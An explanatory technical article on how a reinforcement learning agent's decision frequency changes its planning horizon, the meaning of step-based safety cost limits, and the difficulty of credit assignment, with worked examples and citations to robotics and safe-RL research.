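# How an agent's decision frequency affects its planning horizon and its safety

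## Decision rate, physical time and planning horizon

An artificial agent's decision rate is how many times per second it takes in an observation and chooses an action. The controller of a robot arm may decide fifty times a second, while a treatment policy learned from hospital records may decide once every four hours. Designers can choose the rate within the limits set by sensors, motors and computing power. Their choice can change how far ahead the agent takes consequences into account, how well it learns, and whether it stays within its safety limits. Safety is the practical worry, because engineers may test an agent at one rate and then run it, or a retrained successor, at another.

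Many of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) train an agent to control a simulated rotating detonation engine, in which combustion waves travel round a ring-shaped chamber. The agent receives an observation of the waves and chooses an action, here a setting of the fuel injection pressure. The action moves the engine to a new state, and the simulation computes a reward for the result. This cycle repeats, and each pass through it is a step. The rule that maps observations to actions, usually a neural network, is the agent's policy, and learning adjusts the policy so that it earns more reward.

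### Steps and seconds

The standard discrete-time model of this loop ignores how much time passes between two observations, and practitioners usually keep that interval constant (*Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options*, 2022). Many algorithms also assume that the environment does not change while the agent is choosing an action. De Asis and Sutton (2024) object in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that physical systems keep changing during that time; for example, a falling robot continues to fall while it computes its next action.

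*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) distinguishes the number of steps, k, from physical time, t = kδ, where δ is the time between one decision and the next. Six thousand steps last one minute if δ is 10 milliseconds and five minutes if δ is 50 milliseconds. In the paper's model, the agent measures the state once every δ and holds its chosen action constant until the next measurement, which control engineers call sample-and-hold.

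### The discount factor and the horizon

An agent rarely tries to maximise the reward of the next step alone. It maximises the return, a weighted sum of the rewards to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1, and each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ. A value near 0 makes the agent short-sighted, and a value near 1 makes it weigh distant rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that discounting also keeps the sum of bounded rewards finite, even for a task that never ends.

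The weights 1, γ, γ² … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is a rule of thumb for the agent's effective horizon in steps. With γ = 0.99 it is 100. The rule is loose, since a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of about 0.37, and everything beyond that point still makes up about 37 percent of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly as the number of steps that covers all but a chosen share ε of the total weight. For these weights, that is log ε / log γ, rounded up. Leaving out 5 percent gives 299 steps for γ = 0.99, about three times the rule of thumb. A reward past either horizon can still influence the agent's choices if no nearer reward competes with it.

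Both measures count steps, so converting them to physical time means multiplying by δ. The rule of thumb becomes δ/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99:

| Decision interval δ | Decisions per second | Horizon in steps | Horizon in physical time | Time holding 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 20 | 100 | 5 s | about 15 s |
| 10 ms | 100 | 100 | 1 s | about 3 s |
| 2 ms | 500 | 100 | 0.2 s | about 0.6 s |

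The agent's settings are the same in every row except for δ. A fall three seconds from now is well inside the horizon of an agent trained at 50 ms but far outside that of an agent trained at 2 ms. If γ stays fixed while δ shrinks towards zero, the physical horizon also shrinks towards zero. This is somewhat counterintuitive because, as Tallec and colleagues note, a shorter interval should in principle only improve performance.

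Holme and colleagues tried decision intervals from 0.25 to 8 units of simulated time, a 32-fold range. With a fixed γ, the physical planning horizon would also have varied 32-fold. They instead adjusted γ to the interval, which is the usual remedy.

### Four quantities that people confuse

An engineer who says "the robot runs at 50 hertz" may be referring to the decision interval, the simulator's time step, the response latency or the execution horizon. Each of these can change while the others stay fixed.

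A simulator advances its equations of motion in small time steps, usually shorter than the agent's decision interval, because large steps make the computed physics unstable. In the robot simulator Isaac Lab, the user sets the physics step and the number of physics steps per decision separately, and the decision interval is their product. According to Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_env*, the program takes one action from the agent, applies it at each of those physics steps, and only then computes a new observation. Farama's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the announcement of a widely used set of simulated robots, gives the same formula and recommends a decision interval between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds. Shorter intervals allow more precise movement but require more actions to reach a goal.

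The decision interval δ is the product of the physics step and the number of physics steps per decision, so it is easy to change by accident. Suppose a simulation has a 2 ms physics step and five physics steps per decision, which makes δ 10 ms. If someone halves the physics step for accuracy and keeps five steps per decision, δ falls to 5 ms. An agent retrained with γ = 0.99 then has a planning horizon of half a second instead of one second.

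Response latency is the time from an observation to the start of the action chosen from it. In a simulator that waits for the agent, it is zero whatever the decision interval. On a real machine, *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) divides it into the delay on the way to the computer that runs the policy, the computation time, and the delay on the way back. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, uses "latency" only for the time until the result is ready. It calls the whole time until the action starts "observation age", which includes any wait between the result and the action.

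Latency matters most for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that one pass through such a model takes 50 to 300 ms, while the joint motors need a new target at least every 20 ms. For example, Physical Intelligence's model π0 is meant to produce one action every 20 ms, but on a fast desktop graphics card it takes 46 ms to complete a preparatory stage before it starts to generate any action (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*).

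The common way around this is to have the model predict a sequence, or chunk, of future actions from one observation. The robot carries out some of them while the model computes the next chunk. The execution horizon is the number of actions the robot carries out before it switches to the new chunk. π0 predicts 50 actions at a time. On robots that take 20 actions per second, it replans after 16 actions, or 0.8 seconds. On robots that take 50 per second, it replans after 25, or 0.5 seconds, so these robots act every 20 ms but make a new decision from a new observation only every half second.

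During that half second, the information behind each action gets older. With a latency of 100 ms, the first action of a chunk is based on an observation 100 ms old, the next on one 120 ms old, and so on up to 580 ms for the twenty-fifth. If someone bumps the table halfway through, only the low-level motor control responds, and it holds the commanded positions even if another response would be better. A high action rate therefore does not show that the agent reacts quickly.

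### Retraining an agent or rerunning a finished one

Changing the decision rate can mean two quite different things.

If engineers retrain the agent at the new interval, the discount factor applies to steps of a new length, so the planning horizon changes as shown in the table unless they adjust γ. Retraining at a shorter interval also puts more actions between a cause and its effect. This makes credit assignment harder, which means the agent has more difficulty learning which earlier action led to a later result. Retraining produces a new policy, whose behavior depends on the new training.

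Or they may take a frozen policy, one whose training is over, and run it faster or slower. The table does not apply here, because the discount factor γ shaped the policy only during training. At run time the network just maps each observation to an action. An agent trained at 10 ms does not become twice as far-sighted when it decides every 20 ms, but its actions last twice as long. A motor force that the policy learned to apply for 10 ms now acts for 20 ms, so the state changes more before the next correction. If the actions are target positions along a path, issuing them more quickly makes the robot move faster. If the policy takes in several past observations, the time between them also no longer matches what it was trained on.

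When an agent breaks a limit in a safety test at a new decision rate, the possible causes depend on whether it was retrained. A shortened horizon is one possible cause if it was. A frozen policy was trained with the same horizon as before, so the cause must be the timing of its observations and actions.

A planner chooses its action by predicting what will happen over the next N steps, so its horizon is Nδ seconds, and changing δ changes that horizon without retraining. Fifty steps cover one second at 20 ms and half a second at 10 ms. Similarly, when a policy predicts actions in chunks of fixed length, each chunk covers less time if the actions are closer together. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, fine-tuned a successor of π0 with different chunk lengths on two simulated benchmarks with moving objects. The best length was 25 actions on the benchmark that ran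 at 25 actions per second and 30 on the one that ran at 30, which is one second in both cases. With longer chunks, the robot kept following a plan made for an object that had since moved. The two rates are close together, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that designers should choose these horizons in seconds rather than in steps.

### Three kinds of safety claim

"This agent is safe" can also mean several things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. Three broad kinds of claim matter for how the decision rate affects safety: a limit on total safety cost, a rule that must hold at every moment, and a measured accident rate.

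Under a limit on total safety cost, the environment records a cost whenever the agent breaks a safety rule, and training looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit. This approach is popular partly because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can trade one against the other with a single weight. But the limit applies only to the average. If nine runs have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 50, the average is 5, which meets a limit of 5. Similarly, some individual actions can be unsafe while the policy stays within the limit in expectation, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Experimenters also cannot observe the expected cost directly and must estimate it from a finite number of test runs, as *Sampling-Based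 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges of its own experiments.

One strict kind of safety rule must hold at every moment. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) writes such a rule using a function h of the state that is positive when the state breaks the rule, and requires h ≤ 0 at every step. The paper turns this into a condition on the starting state by taking the largest value h reaches along the whole run. If that value is not positive, the agent never broke the rule at any step. Control engineers support the same kind of claim with control barrier functions, which rule out actions that would leave a safe set. However, checking the condition at every step does not by itself guarantee that it holds between steps. A car at 20 metres per second travels a metre between two decisions 50 ms apart, and it could break the rule within that metre even if both checks pass.

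A measured accident rate is the number of accidents per run, hour or step. Measuring it requires no theory of the agent, but the result applies only to the test conditions, including the decision rate. Small samples leave the rate very uncertain. After 100 runs without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For a given rate per step, the time between accidents also depends on how often the agent decides. One accident per 10,000 steps means one every 500 seconds if the agent decides every 50 ms, and one every 20 seconds if it decides every 2 ms.

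A cost budget can bound the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state, which is the theoretical counterpart of the accident rate. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the costs so that, without discounting, meeting the budget keeps the expected number of unsafe steps in a run below a tolerance p. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also below p. However, a probability below p does not guarantee an expected number below p, because a single bad run can contain many unsafe steps. Half a second in an unsafe state counts as 10 steps at 50 ms and as 250 at 2 ms. With discounting, the guarantee can fail by an amount of order pT(1−γ), where T is the number of steps in the run. Dividing a run of the same duration into more steps raises T, which loosens the guarantee unless γ moves closer to 1.

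## How step length changes what future rewards and safety costs are worth

If engineers shorten the decision interval δ without changing the discount factor, the planning horizon in seconds also gets shorter. They can avoid this by defining the return in physical time before dividing it into steps. Safety costs also need to be defined in physical time, but common benchmarks still measure both the costs and their limits in steps.

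### Deriving the discount from physical time

Tallec and colleagues start with an agent that earns reward continuously, at a rate of r(t) per second. Its return is an integral over time:

R = ∫ γ^t r(t) dt, for t from 0 to ∞

In this formula γ is the discount per second. A digital agent observes the state only at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, so it has to approximate the integral by a sum of rectangles, each δ wide:

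R_δ = r(0)·δ + γ^δ·r(δ)·δ + γ^(2δ)·r(2δ)·δ + …

This is the ordinary discounted return with a per-step discount of γ_δ = γ^δ and a per-step reward of δ·r. These two substitutions are the rescaling rule. They work because an event t seconds away is t/δ steps away, so its weight is (γ^δ)^(t/δ) = γ^t for any δ.

With a discount of γ per second and steps of δ seconds, the discount per step is γ^δ and the horizon is δ/(1−γ^δ) seconds, which approaches −1/ln γ as δ shrinks. An agent with a discount of 0.99 per step at 50 ms has a horizon of 5 seconds and a discount per second of 0.99^20, or about 0.818. Keeping the discount per second fixed gives 0.998 per step at 10 ms and 0.9996 at 2 ms, and the horizon stays within one percent of 5 seconds. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) uses these three pairs of step length and discount for a simulated pendulum.

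Other papers write the rule differently. *Value Iteration in Continuous Actions, States and Time* (2021) uses a discount rate ρ and sets γ_δ = e^(−ρδ), so the horizon is about 1/ρ seconds. In *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2023) start from a discount factor of 0.99 at 16 ms and use 0.99^(δ/16) at an interval of δ milliseconds. Holme and colleagues choose a horizon T and set γ_δ = 1 − δ/T. This is close to e^(−δ/T) when δ is much smaller than T, but when δ equals T it is zero, while the exponential is about 0.37.

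The rule keeps the agent's objective the same, but that objective is still harder to learn at some decision rates than at others. Farrahi and Mahmood found that scaling the discount alone made performance more sensitive to the interval between decisions. Tallec and colleagues prove that, even with the right discount, the differences in value between single actions shrink as the step length δ gets smaller.

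Some researchers avoid the problem by stating the horizon in seconds. OpenAI did this in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where the agent chose an action every 0.133 seconds of game time. A discount of 0.9993 per step gave it a horizon of about 180 seconds. *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) does the same for a robot that chooses an action 50 times a second. A discount of 0.8 per step gives that robot a horizon of about 0.1 seconds, and a discount of 0.98 gives it about 1 second.

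Other papers use the same discount regardless of step length. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots with safety costs, uses 0.99 for all its tasks, although the robots' decision intervals range from 8 to 50 ms. This discount gives a horizon of 100 steps, which is 0.8 seconds for a two-legged walker that decides every 8 ms and 5 seconds for a six-legged robot that decides every 50 ms.

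### Steady rewards and one-off rewards

The factor δ in the reward applies only to rewards that accumulate over time. In the crouching task in *CRAX*, the humanoid receives a reward equal to its forward speed plus 1 at every step. If it decides five times as often, it collects five times as much reward for the same walk, unless the designer multiplies the reward by δ. In the navigation task, the reward is how much closer the agent gets to the goal, plus a bonus on arrival. These rewards add up to the same total however many steps the trip takes, so multiplying them by δ would be a mistake.

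When an agent receives both per-step rewards and one-time penalties, shortening the step can reduce the relative weight of an accident. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for staying upright and loses 100 once if it hits a wall. With 50 ms steps and a discount of 0.99, staying upright forever is worth 1/(1−0.99) = 100, so one collision cancels all of it. With 10 ms steps and the correctly rescaled discount of 0.998, staying upright forever is worth 500 but the collision penalty is still 100, so the penalty has one fifth of its former weight relative to the steady reward. The designer can restore the balance by reducing the reward to 0.2 per step.

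### A gain now and a loss two seconds later

The discount alone can also reverse a decision. As an invented example, suppose an agent can gain 1 immediately if it accepts losing 5 two seconds later. Both amounts occur only once, so the step length affects only their discounts.

| Decision interval | Discount per step | Steps until the loss | Weight of the loss | Value of accepting | Best choice |
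|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.99 | 40 | 0.67 | 1 − 3.34 = −2.34 | refuse |
| 10 ms | 0.99 | 200 | 0.13 | 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 | accept |
| 10 ms | 0.998 | 200 | 0.67 | 1 − 3.35 = −2.35 | refuse |

With a discount of 0.99, a loss more than 160 steps away has a weight below one fifth, so the agent accepts. If the loss is two seconds away, the agent's choice changes at a step length of about 12.5 ms, so an agent trained at 15 ms should refuse and one trained at 10 ms should accept.

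If the loss is a fall or a collision, the second agent is less safe than the first, even though its training worked perfectly. It maximises the return its designers specified, so more training would only make it accept the loss more reliably. Changing the discount to 0.998 fixes the problem.

### When the first reward arrives

Tallec and colleagues' sum takes both the discount and the reward from the start of each interval. In many robot environments, however, the program computes the reward from the next state, for example from the distance covered since the last decision. De Asis and Sutton point out that the ordinary return then combines a discount from the start of the interval with a reward from its end. The first reward arrives δ seconds after the action but gets the full weight of 1, when its weight should be γ^δ. Their correction starts discounting one interval earlier:

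γ^(δ₁)·R₁·δ₁ + γ^(δ₁+δ₂)·R₂·δ₂ + …

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the lengths of the first and second intervals, which may differ, and R₁ and R₂ are the reward rates observed at their ends.

Both versions approach the true integral as the intervals shrink. To compare them at coarser intervals, De Asis and Sutton generated millions of random three-second reward signals and cut each into 5 to 100 intervals. The ordinary return had the larger average error in every setting, though the gap narrowed as the discount approached 1.

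With a constant interval, the correction multiplies every option's return by the same factor, γ^δ, so the best choice stays the same and the result of the gain-and-loss example doesn't change. The correction matters when the interval varies, as it does when communication delays hold up a robot or when the agent decides how long to keep each action, as in *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options*.

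De Asis and Sutton tested varying intervals on a simulated servo motor that had to reach a target position. The intervals averaged 40, 80 or 120 ms, with random variation and a 1 percent chance of a stall of about one second. When both versions were well tuned, the corrected return never did worse than the ordinary one, and its advantage grew with the interval. The discount was 0.25 per second, so the corrected return counted a reward that arrived after a one-second stall at a quarter of its value, while the ordinary return counted it in full.

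Reducing the weight on a safety cost can understate it. Suppose the servo stalls for one second in a hazardous position that costs 1 per second. At a discount of 0.25 per second, the exact discounted cost is 0.54. The ordinary return counts it as 1 and the corrected return as 0.25. The corrected value is closer, but it underestimates the cost, which is the more dangerous error for safety. If the cost stays constant during the interval, the formula (1−γ^δ)/(−ln γ) gives the exact value. De Asis and Sutton mention using such closed-form integrals as future work.

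### The same second in a hazard zone

Safety benchmarks usually assign a cost to every step on which the agent breaks a rule. In the speed-limit tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), for example, the cost is 1 on each step above the limit and 0 otherwise. Suppose two robots move identically, and each spends one second in a hazard zone that also has a cost of 1 per step. The total cost is 20 for a robot that decides every 50 ms and 100 for one that decides every 10 ms. If the limit on total cost is 25, the first robot passes and the second fails.

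Slowing the agent down has the opposite effect, which is worse for safety. At 100 ms per step, each second in the zone adds 10 to the safety cost, so a limit of 25 allows 2.5 seconds there. A retrained agent could double its time in danger and still have the same safety score.

Multiplying the cost per second by δ solves this problem too. If the zone costs 20 per second, each step costs 1 at 50 ms and 0.2 at 10 ms, so one second in the zone costs 20 at both rates. A simpler choice is a cost of 1 per second, which makes the total equal to the number of seconds in the zone. The limit of 25 steps at 50 ms then becomes 1.25 seconds.

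With discounting, leaving everything unscaled produces two opposing errors. The following table applies the formulas above to this invented example, giving the discounted cost of one second in the zone depending on when that second begins.

| The second begins | 50 ms, discount 0.99, cost 1 per step | 10 ms, discount 0.99, cost 1 per step | 10 ms, discount 0.998, cost 0.2 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
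| now | 18.2 | 63.4 | 18.1 |
| in 2 seconds | 12.2 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| in 5 seconds | 6.7 | 0.4 | 6.7 |

With 10 ms steps, the unscaled version gives an immediate hazard more than three times the weight it has with 50 ms steps, and gives a hazard five seconds away almost no weight. The agent becomes too cautious about immediate hazards and nearly ignores later ones, and no single change to the cost limit can correct both errors.

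### Limits set in steps

A safety cost limit of 25 per episode is a convention in this field. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to navigation episodes of 1,000 steps, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to all of its Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *CRAX*, by Tomilin and colleagues, uses it throughout, with episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps. The last two columns below convert the limit into time, assuming each unsafe step adds a cost of 1. Some *CRAX* tasks weight or grade their costs, so the actual time allowed can differ.

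| *CRAX* task | Decision interval | Episode length | Unsafe time allowed | Share of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching past hazards | 20 ms | 200 steps, 4 s | 0.5 s | 12.5% |
| Six-legged robot keeping two feet off the floor | 50 ms | 500 steps, 25 s | 1.25 s | 5% |
| Sphere steering between hazards | 8 ms | 1,000 steps, 8 s | 0.2 s | 2.5% |
| Humanoid under a speed limit | 15 ms | 2,000 steps, 30 s | 0.38 s | 1.25% |

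This isn't a problem when researchers compare algorithms on the same task, since every algorithm is held to the same limit. But "safe at a limit of 25" means something different on each task, and its meaning on a single task would change if the interval changed.

The effect of a shorter step on a safety limit depends on whether the episode keeps the same number of steps or the same duration. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps of 50 ms, for a total of 50 seconds, and a limit of 25 unsafe steps. If the step is shortened to 10 ms and the episode still has 1,000 steps, it lasts only 10 seconds. The agent may still be unsafe for 2.5 percent of the time, but the test misses any danger that takes longer than 10 seconds to develop. If the episode still lasts 50 seconds, it has 5,000 steps, and the same limit allows the agent to be unsafe for only 0.5 percent of the time. The designer would have to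 raise the limit to 125 steps to keep the original standard.

A short planning horizon does not necessarily push the measured cost above such a limit. Tomilin and colleagues varied the discount from 0.95 to 0.995 on the sphere task, which stretches the horizon from 0.16 to 1.6 seconds. The average cost stayed between 23.8 and 25.2 for all four algorithms, probably because they adjust how heavily they penalise costs until the total comes close to the limit. The limit then largely determines how much unsafe time the agent accumulates, so an error in the limit's units directly changes the agent's behavior.

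Discounted limits need a further conversion. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) starts from an interpretable limit of at most 10 percent unsafe steps and divides it by 1−γ_δ to get a limit on discounted cost. With a discount of 0.99, the result is 0.1/0.01 = 10. Suppose an engineer moves this agent from 50 to 10 ms steps and correctly changes the discount to 0.998, but leaves the cost at 1 per unsafe step and the limit at 10. The limit now allows only 10 × 0.002 = 2 percent unsafe steps, which is five times stricter than intended. Scaling the cost to 0.2 per unsafe step brings the allowance back to 10 percent.

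Discounting also changes how many unsafe steps a cost limit allows. Over 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 allows 2.5 percent of steps to be unsafe if costs are undiscounted, but about 25 percent if they are discounted at 0.99 and the violations are spread evenly. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with discounted costs but judge the finished policies by undiscounted totals, so the 2.5 percent figure applies to their safety scores.

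Some safety guarantees depend explicitly on the number of steps. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) connects a discounted constraint to safety over T steps. For a tolerated risk of ε, it requires some available policy to have a risk of at most γ_δ^T(1−γ_δ)ε, where γ_δ is the discount per step. Over 10 seconds, the factor in front of ε is about 0.0013 with 50 ms steps and a discount of 0.99. With 10 ms steps and the same discount, it falls to about 0.0000004, which hardly any policy could meet. Rescaling the discount to 0.998 raises the factor to 0.00027, which is still five times stricter than at 50 ms because 1−γ_δ is five times smaller.

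Limiting the probability of being unsafe at any given moment avoids the problem of adding up costs over steps. Wachi and colleagues describe a constraint that bounds the expected cost at every step h by a threshold ξ_h. If the cost is 1 when the agent is unsafe and 0 otherwise, the threshold is a probability and doesn't need to be scaled by δ. A threshold that varies over the run must still be re-indexed when the step length changes, since step 100 comes after 5 seconds at 50 ms per step and after 1 second at 10 ms.

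### Costs per unit of time

Mathematicians have long studied constrained decision problems in which costs accumulate continuously. In the model of Guo and Song (2011), in *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces*, a system jumps between states at random moments, and the controller's actions influence how soon and where it jumps. Each cost has a rate c_n, and its expected discounted total must stay below a limit d_n:

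E ∫ e^(−αt) c_n dt ≤ d_n, for t from 0 to ∞

The discount rate α is per unit of time, and δ does not appear. Guo and Song give conditions under which a best policy within the limits exists and show how to find it using linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

*Constrained total undiscounted continuous-time Markov decision processes* (2013) removes the discount. With a cost rate of 1 in a hazard zone, the cost limit is the maximum expected number of seconds the system may spend there over its whole run. Wei and Chen (2014), in *Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria*, treat a run of fixed duration, which corresponds to an episode limit in seconds.

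These models provide a way to state a limit that does not depend on the decision rate. A digital agent may still exceed that limit, because it must wait for its next decision to change its action, while the policies in these models can change the action at any moment.

*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) brings continuous time into the training of neural networks. It discounts by γ^δ and replaces the cost budget with a rule that must hold at every moment. Like *Safe Score Matching*, it expresses this rule through the largest value of a constraint function. Taking more steps in the same place does not raise that maximum, so the number of steps in a hazard zone no longer matters. The paper also counts a test episode as a violation if it contains any unsafe step.

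Their simulated environments still contain per-step costs. In the walking tasks, they adjust the reward terms for the actual interval, but the safety cost is 1 on every step when the robot is too close to a wall. In the navigation tasks, a collision with an obstacle incurs a penalty of 10 on each step while the overlap lasts. Their overall performance score adds such penalties to the task cost at each step, so a collision of the same duration would lower the score five times as much with 10 ms steps as with 50 ms steps.

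## Why credit assignment gets harder as decisions become more frequent

Rescaling the discount factor keeps the planning horizon the same in seconds, but learning still gets harder as the decision interval δ shrinks. An action that lasts 2 ms changes the future much less than one that lasts 50 ms, so the agent gets less evidence about whether the action was a good choice.

### How action values collapse

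Many reinforcement learning methods estimate two kinds of value. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s for one step and then follows its policy. Q-learning estimates Q for the available actions and picks the action with the highest value. Its choice therefore depends on the differences between Q-values in the same state, and Tallec and colleagues prove that these differences shrink in proportion to δ.

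The proof starts with an agent that holds action a for δ seconds. It collects reward at a rate of r(s,a) per second and ends up in a new state s′:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a)·δ + γ^δ·V(s′)

Here γ is the discount per second. If action a moves the state at speed F(s,a), then s′ is about F(s,a)·δ away from s. The value therefore changes by about V′(s)·F(s,a)·δ, where V′ is the slope of the value function. The discount γ^δ is about 1 + δ·ln γ. Substituting both and dropping the terms that are much smaller than δ gives:

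Q(s,a) = V(s) + δ·[r(s,a) + V′(s)·F(s,a) + ln γ·V(s)]

δ multiplies every term that depends on the action. As δ approaches zero, Q(s,a) therefore approaches V(s) for every action, and the ranking of the actions disappears. The calculation already uses the correctly rescaled reward and discount, so a short horizon isn't the cause.

Suppose that choosing the good action instead of the bad one is worth 1 per second. The difference between their Q-values is then 0.05 at 50 ms and 0.002 at 2 ms. If a neural network estimates each value with an error of about 0.02, it will usually rank the two actions correctly at 50 ms. At 2 ms the error is ten times as large as the difference, and the ranking is little better than a coin toss. (An error that raises both values equally does no harm.)

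More data can reduce random errors, but only slowly. Detecting a difference 25 times smaller takes about 25² = 625 times as many independent samples. The faster agent collects 25 times as many samples per second, so it would still need about 25 times as much physical time.

The proof assumes that V changes smoothly from state to state, which isn't always true. From some positions a motor can swing a pendulum straight up to its target, while from slightly different ones it first has to swing the pendulum back and forth to gain speed. Tallec and colleagues note that V can jump at the boundary between these positions. Even a very short action can make a large difference there.

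### Learning the advantage directly

Baird described this collapse informally in 1994 and proposed a remedy, which Tallec and colleagues later extended to deep neural networks. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than following the policy, Q − V. Baird divided it by δ:

A(s,a) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / δ

This turns the advantage into a rate per second. In the example above, the difference between the good and the bad action is 1 at both 50 ms and 2 ms. Tallec and colleagues prove that, for smooth problems, A converges to a limit as δ shrinks, and that this limit still contains the information needed to improve the policy.

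The agent has to learn A directly, because dividing an estimate of Q by δ would magnify the estimate's error along with the differences between actions. At 2 ms, an error of 0.02 would become an error of 10 in a quantity whose differences are about 1. Deep Advantage Updating, the method of Tallec and colleagues, trains one network for V and another for A and combines them as Q = V + δ·A. The factor δ accounts for the small effect of a single action, so neither network has to represent tiny differences.

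Many pairs of V and A give the same Q, since subtracting any amount from V and adding that amount divided by δ to A leaves Q unchanged. Deep Advantage Updating removes this ambiguity by fixing A at zero for the action the current policy prefers. It also makes the learning rates proportional to δ. If they shrink faster than δ, the networks stop learning as δ approaches zero, and if they shrink more slowly, the parameters can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short physical time.

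Dividing by δ doesn't work as neatly for agents that learn the whole distribution of possible returns, which designers may want if they care about rare bad outcomes as well as the average. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the return distributions of different actions also become indistinguishable as δ shrinks. In systems with continuous random disturbances, however, the distributions can differ in proportion to √δ, while their averages differ in proportion to δ. Reducing δ from 50 ms to 2 ms then shrinks the difference between the distributions 5-fold and the difference between the averages 25-fold.

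Dividing by δ preserves the difference in averages but can make the spread grow without limit. Dividing by √δ controls the spread, but the difference in averages still vanishes. Wiltzer and colleagues therefore define the superiority, which extends the advantage to whole distributions. In simulated option trading, an algorithm based on the superiority chose actions more reliably at high decision rates than existing methods did.

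### Guarantees that hold for small intervals

Learning at high decision rates is still possible despite the collapse. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) studies regret, the total return an agent loses during learning compared with an agent that uses the best policy from the start. Earlier guarantees often depend on the number of decisions per run. One, by Duan and Wainwright, contains the fourth power of that number, so shortening the time between decisions from 50 ms to 2 ms multiplies this term by 25⁴, or about 390,000.

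Blanchet and colleagues prove a bound on total loss that grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs and doesn't get worse as δ shrinks. The bound requires the agent's errors to shrink along with the differences it has to detect, so after n runs, its error in estimating how Q changes with the action must be of order δ/√n. The loss per decision grows with the square of this error divided by δ, which makes it about δ/n. A run of T seconds contains T/δ decisions, so the loss per run is about T/n, whatever δ is. Adding this up over all runs gives the logarithm.

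The guarantee requires value functions that behave smoothly. The paper proves it, up to a small extra factor, for an algorithm that also needs to know the general form of the system's equations. The bound can grow exponentially with the duration of a run, and the paper shows that no guarantee this general can avoid such growth. Regret is measured against the best policy at the same δ, so it doesn't include any loss from deciding too rarely. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) gives convergence and stability results that hold for all small time steps in another continuous-time version of Q-learning. These results also rely on the regularity of the underlying system.

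### Noisier policy gradients

Policy gradient methods can do without action values and adjust the policy's parameters directly. The simplest version multiplies the return R of a whole run by the sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of its actions:

G = [∇ log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇ log π(a₁|s₁) + …]·R

Here π(a|s) is the probability (or probability density) that the policy assigns to action a in state s. On average, G points in the direction that increases the expected return. A single run gives only a noisy estimate of that direction, however, and Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that the noise can grow without limit as δ shrinks:

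total variance of G ≥ T·c / (δ·σ²)

The total variance is the sum of the variances over all parameters of the policy. T is the duration of the run in physical time. At every step, the policy adds independent, normally distributed noise with variance σ² to the average action it computes for the current state. If the noise variance differs between components of the action, σ² is the smallest of those variances.

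The theorem requires the constant c, which describes chance in the environment, to be greater than zero. If an experimenter repeats a run many times with the same random numbers in the agent's choices, the variance of the return must be at least c, whatever those numbers are. Random starting states can be enough to satisfy this, even if the environment is deterministic after that.

For a 10-second run with c = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the variance is at least 800 when the agent decides every 50 ms, 4,000 when it decides every 10 ms and 20,000 when it decides every 2 ms.

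The proof uses a single parameter that shifts the average action by the same amount in every state. Each step adds a random term with variance 1/σ² to the gradient for this parameter. These terms are independent, so over T/δ steps their variances add up to T/(δσ²). Multiplying the sum by a return that varies by at least c gives the bound.

Such a shift lasts for the whole run, so its effect on the return, which is the signal, barely depends on δ. But the variance grows 25-fold as δ falls from 50 ms to 2 ms. To average out the noise, the agent needs about 25 times as many runs, each with 25 times as many decisions.

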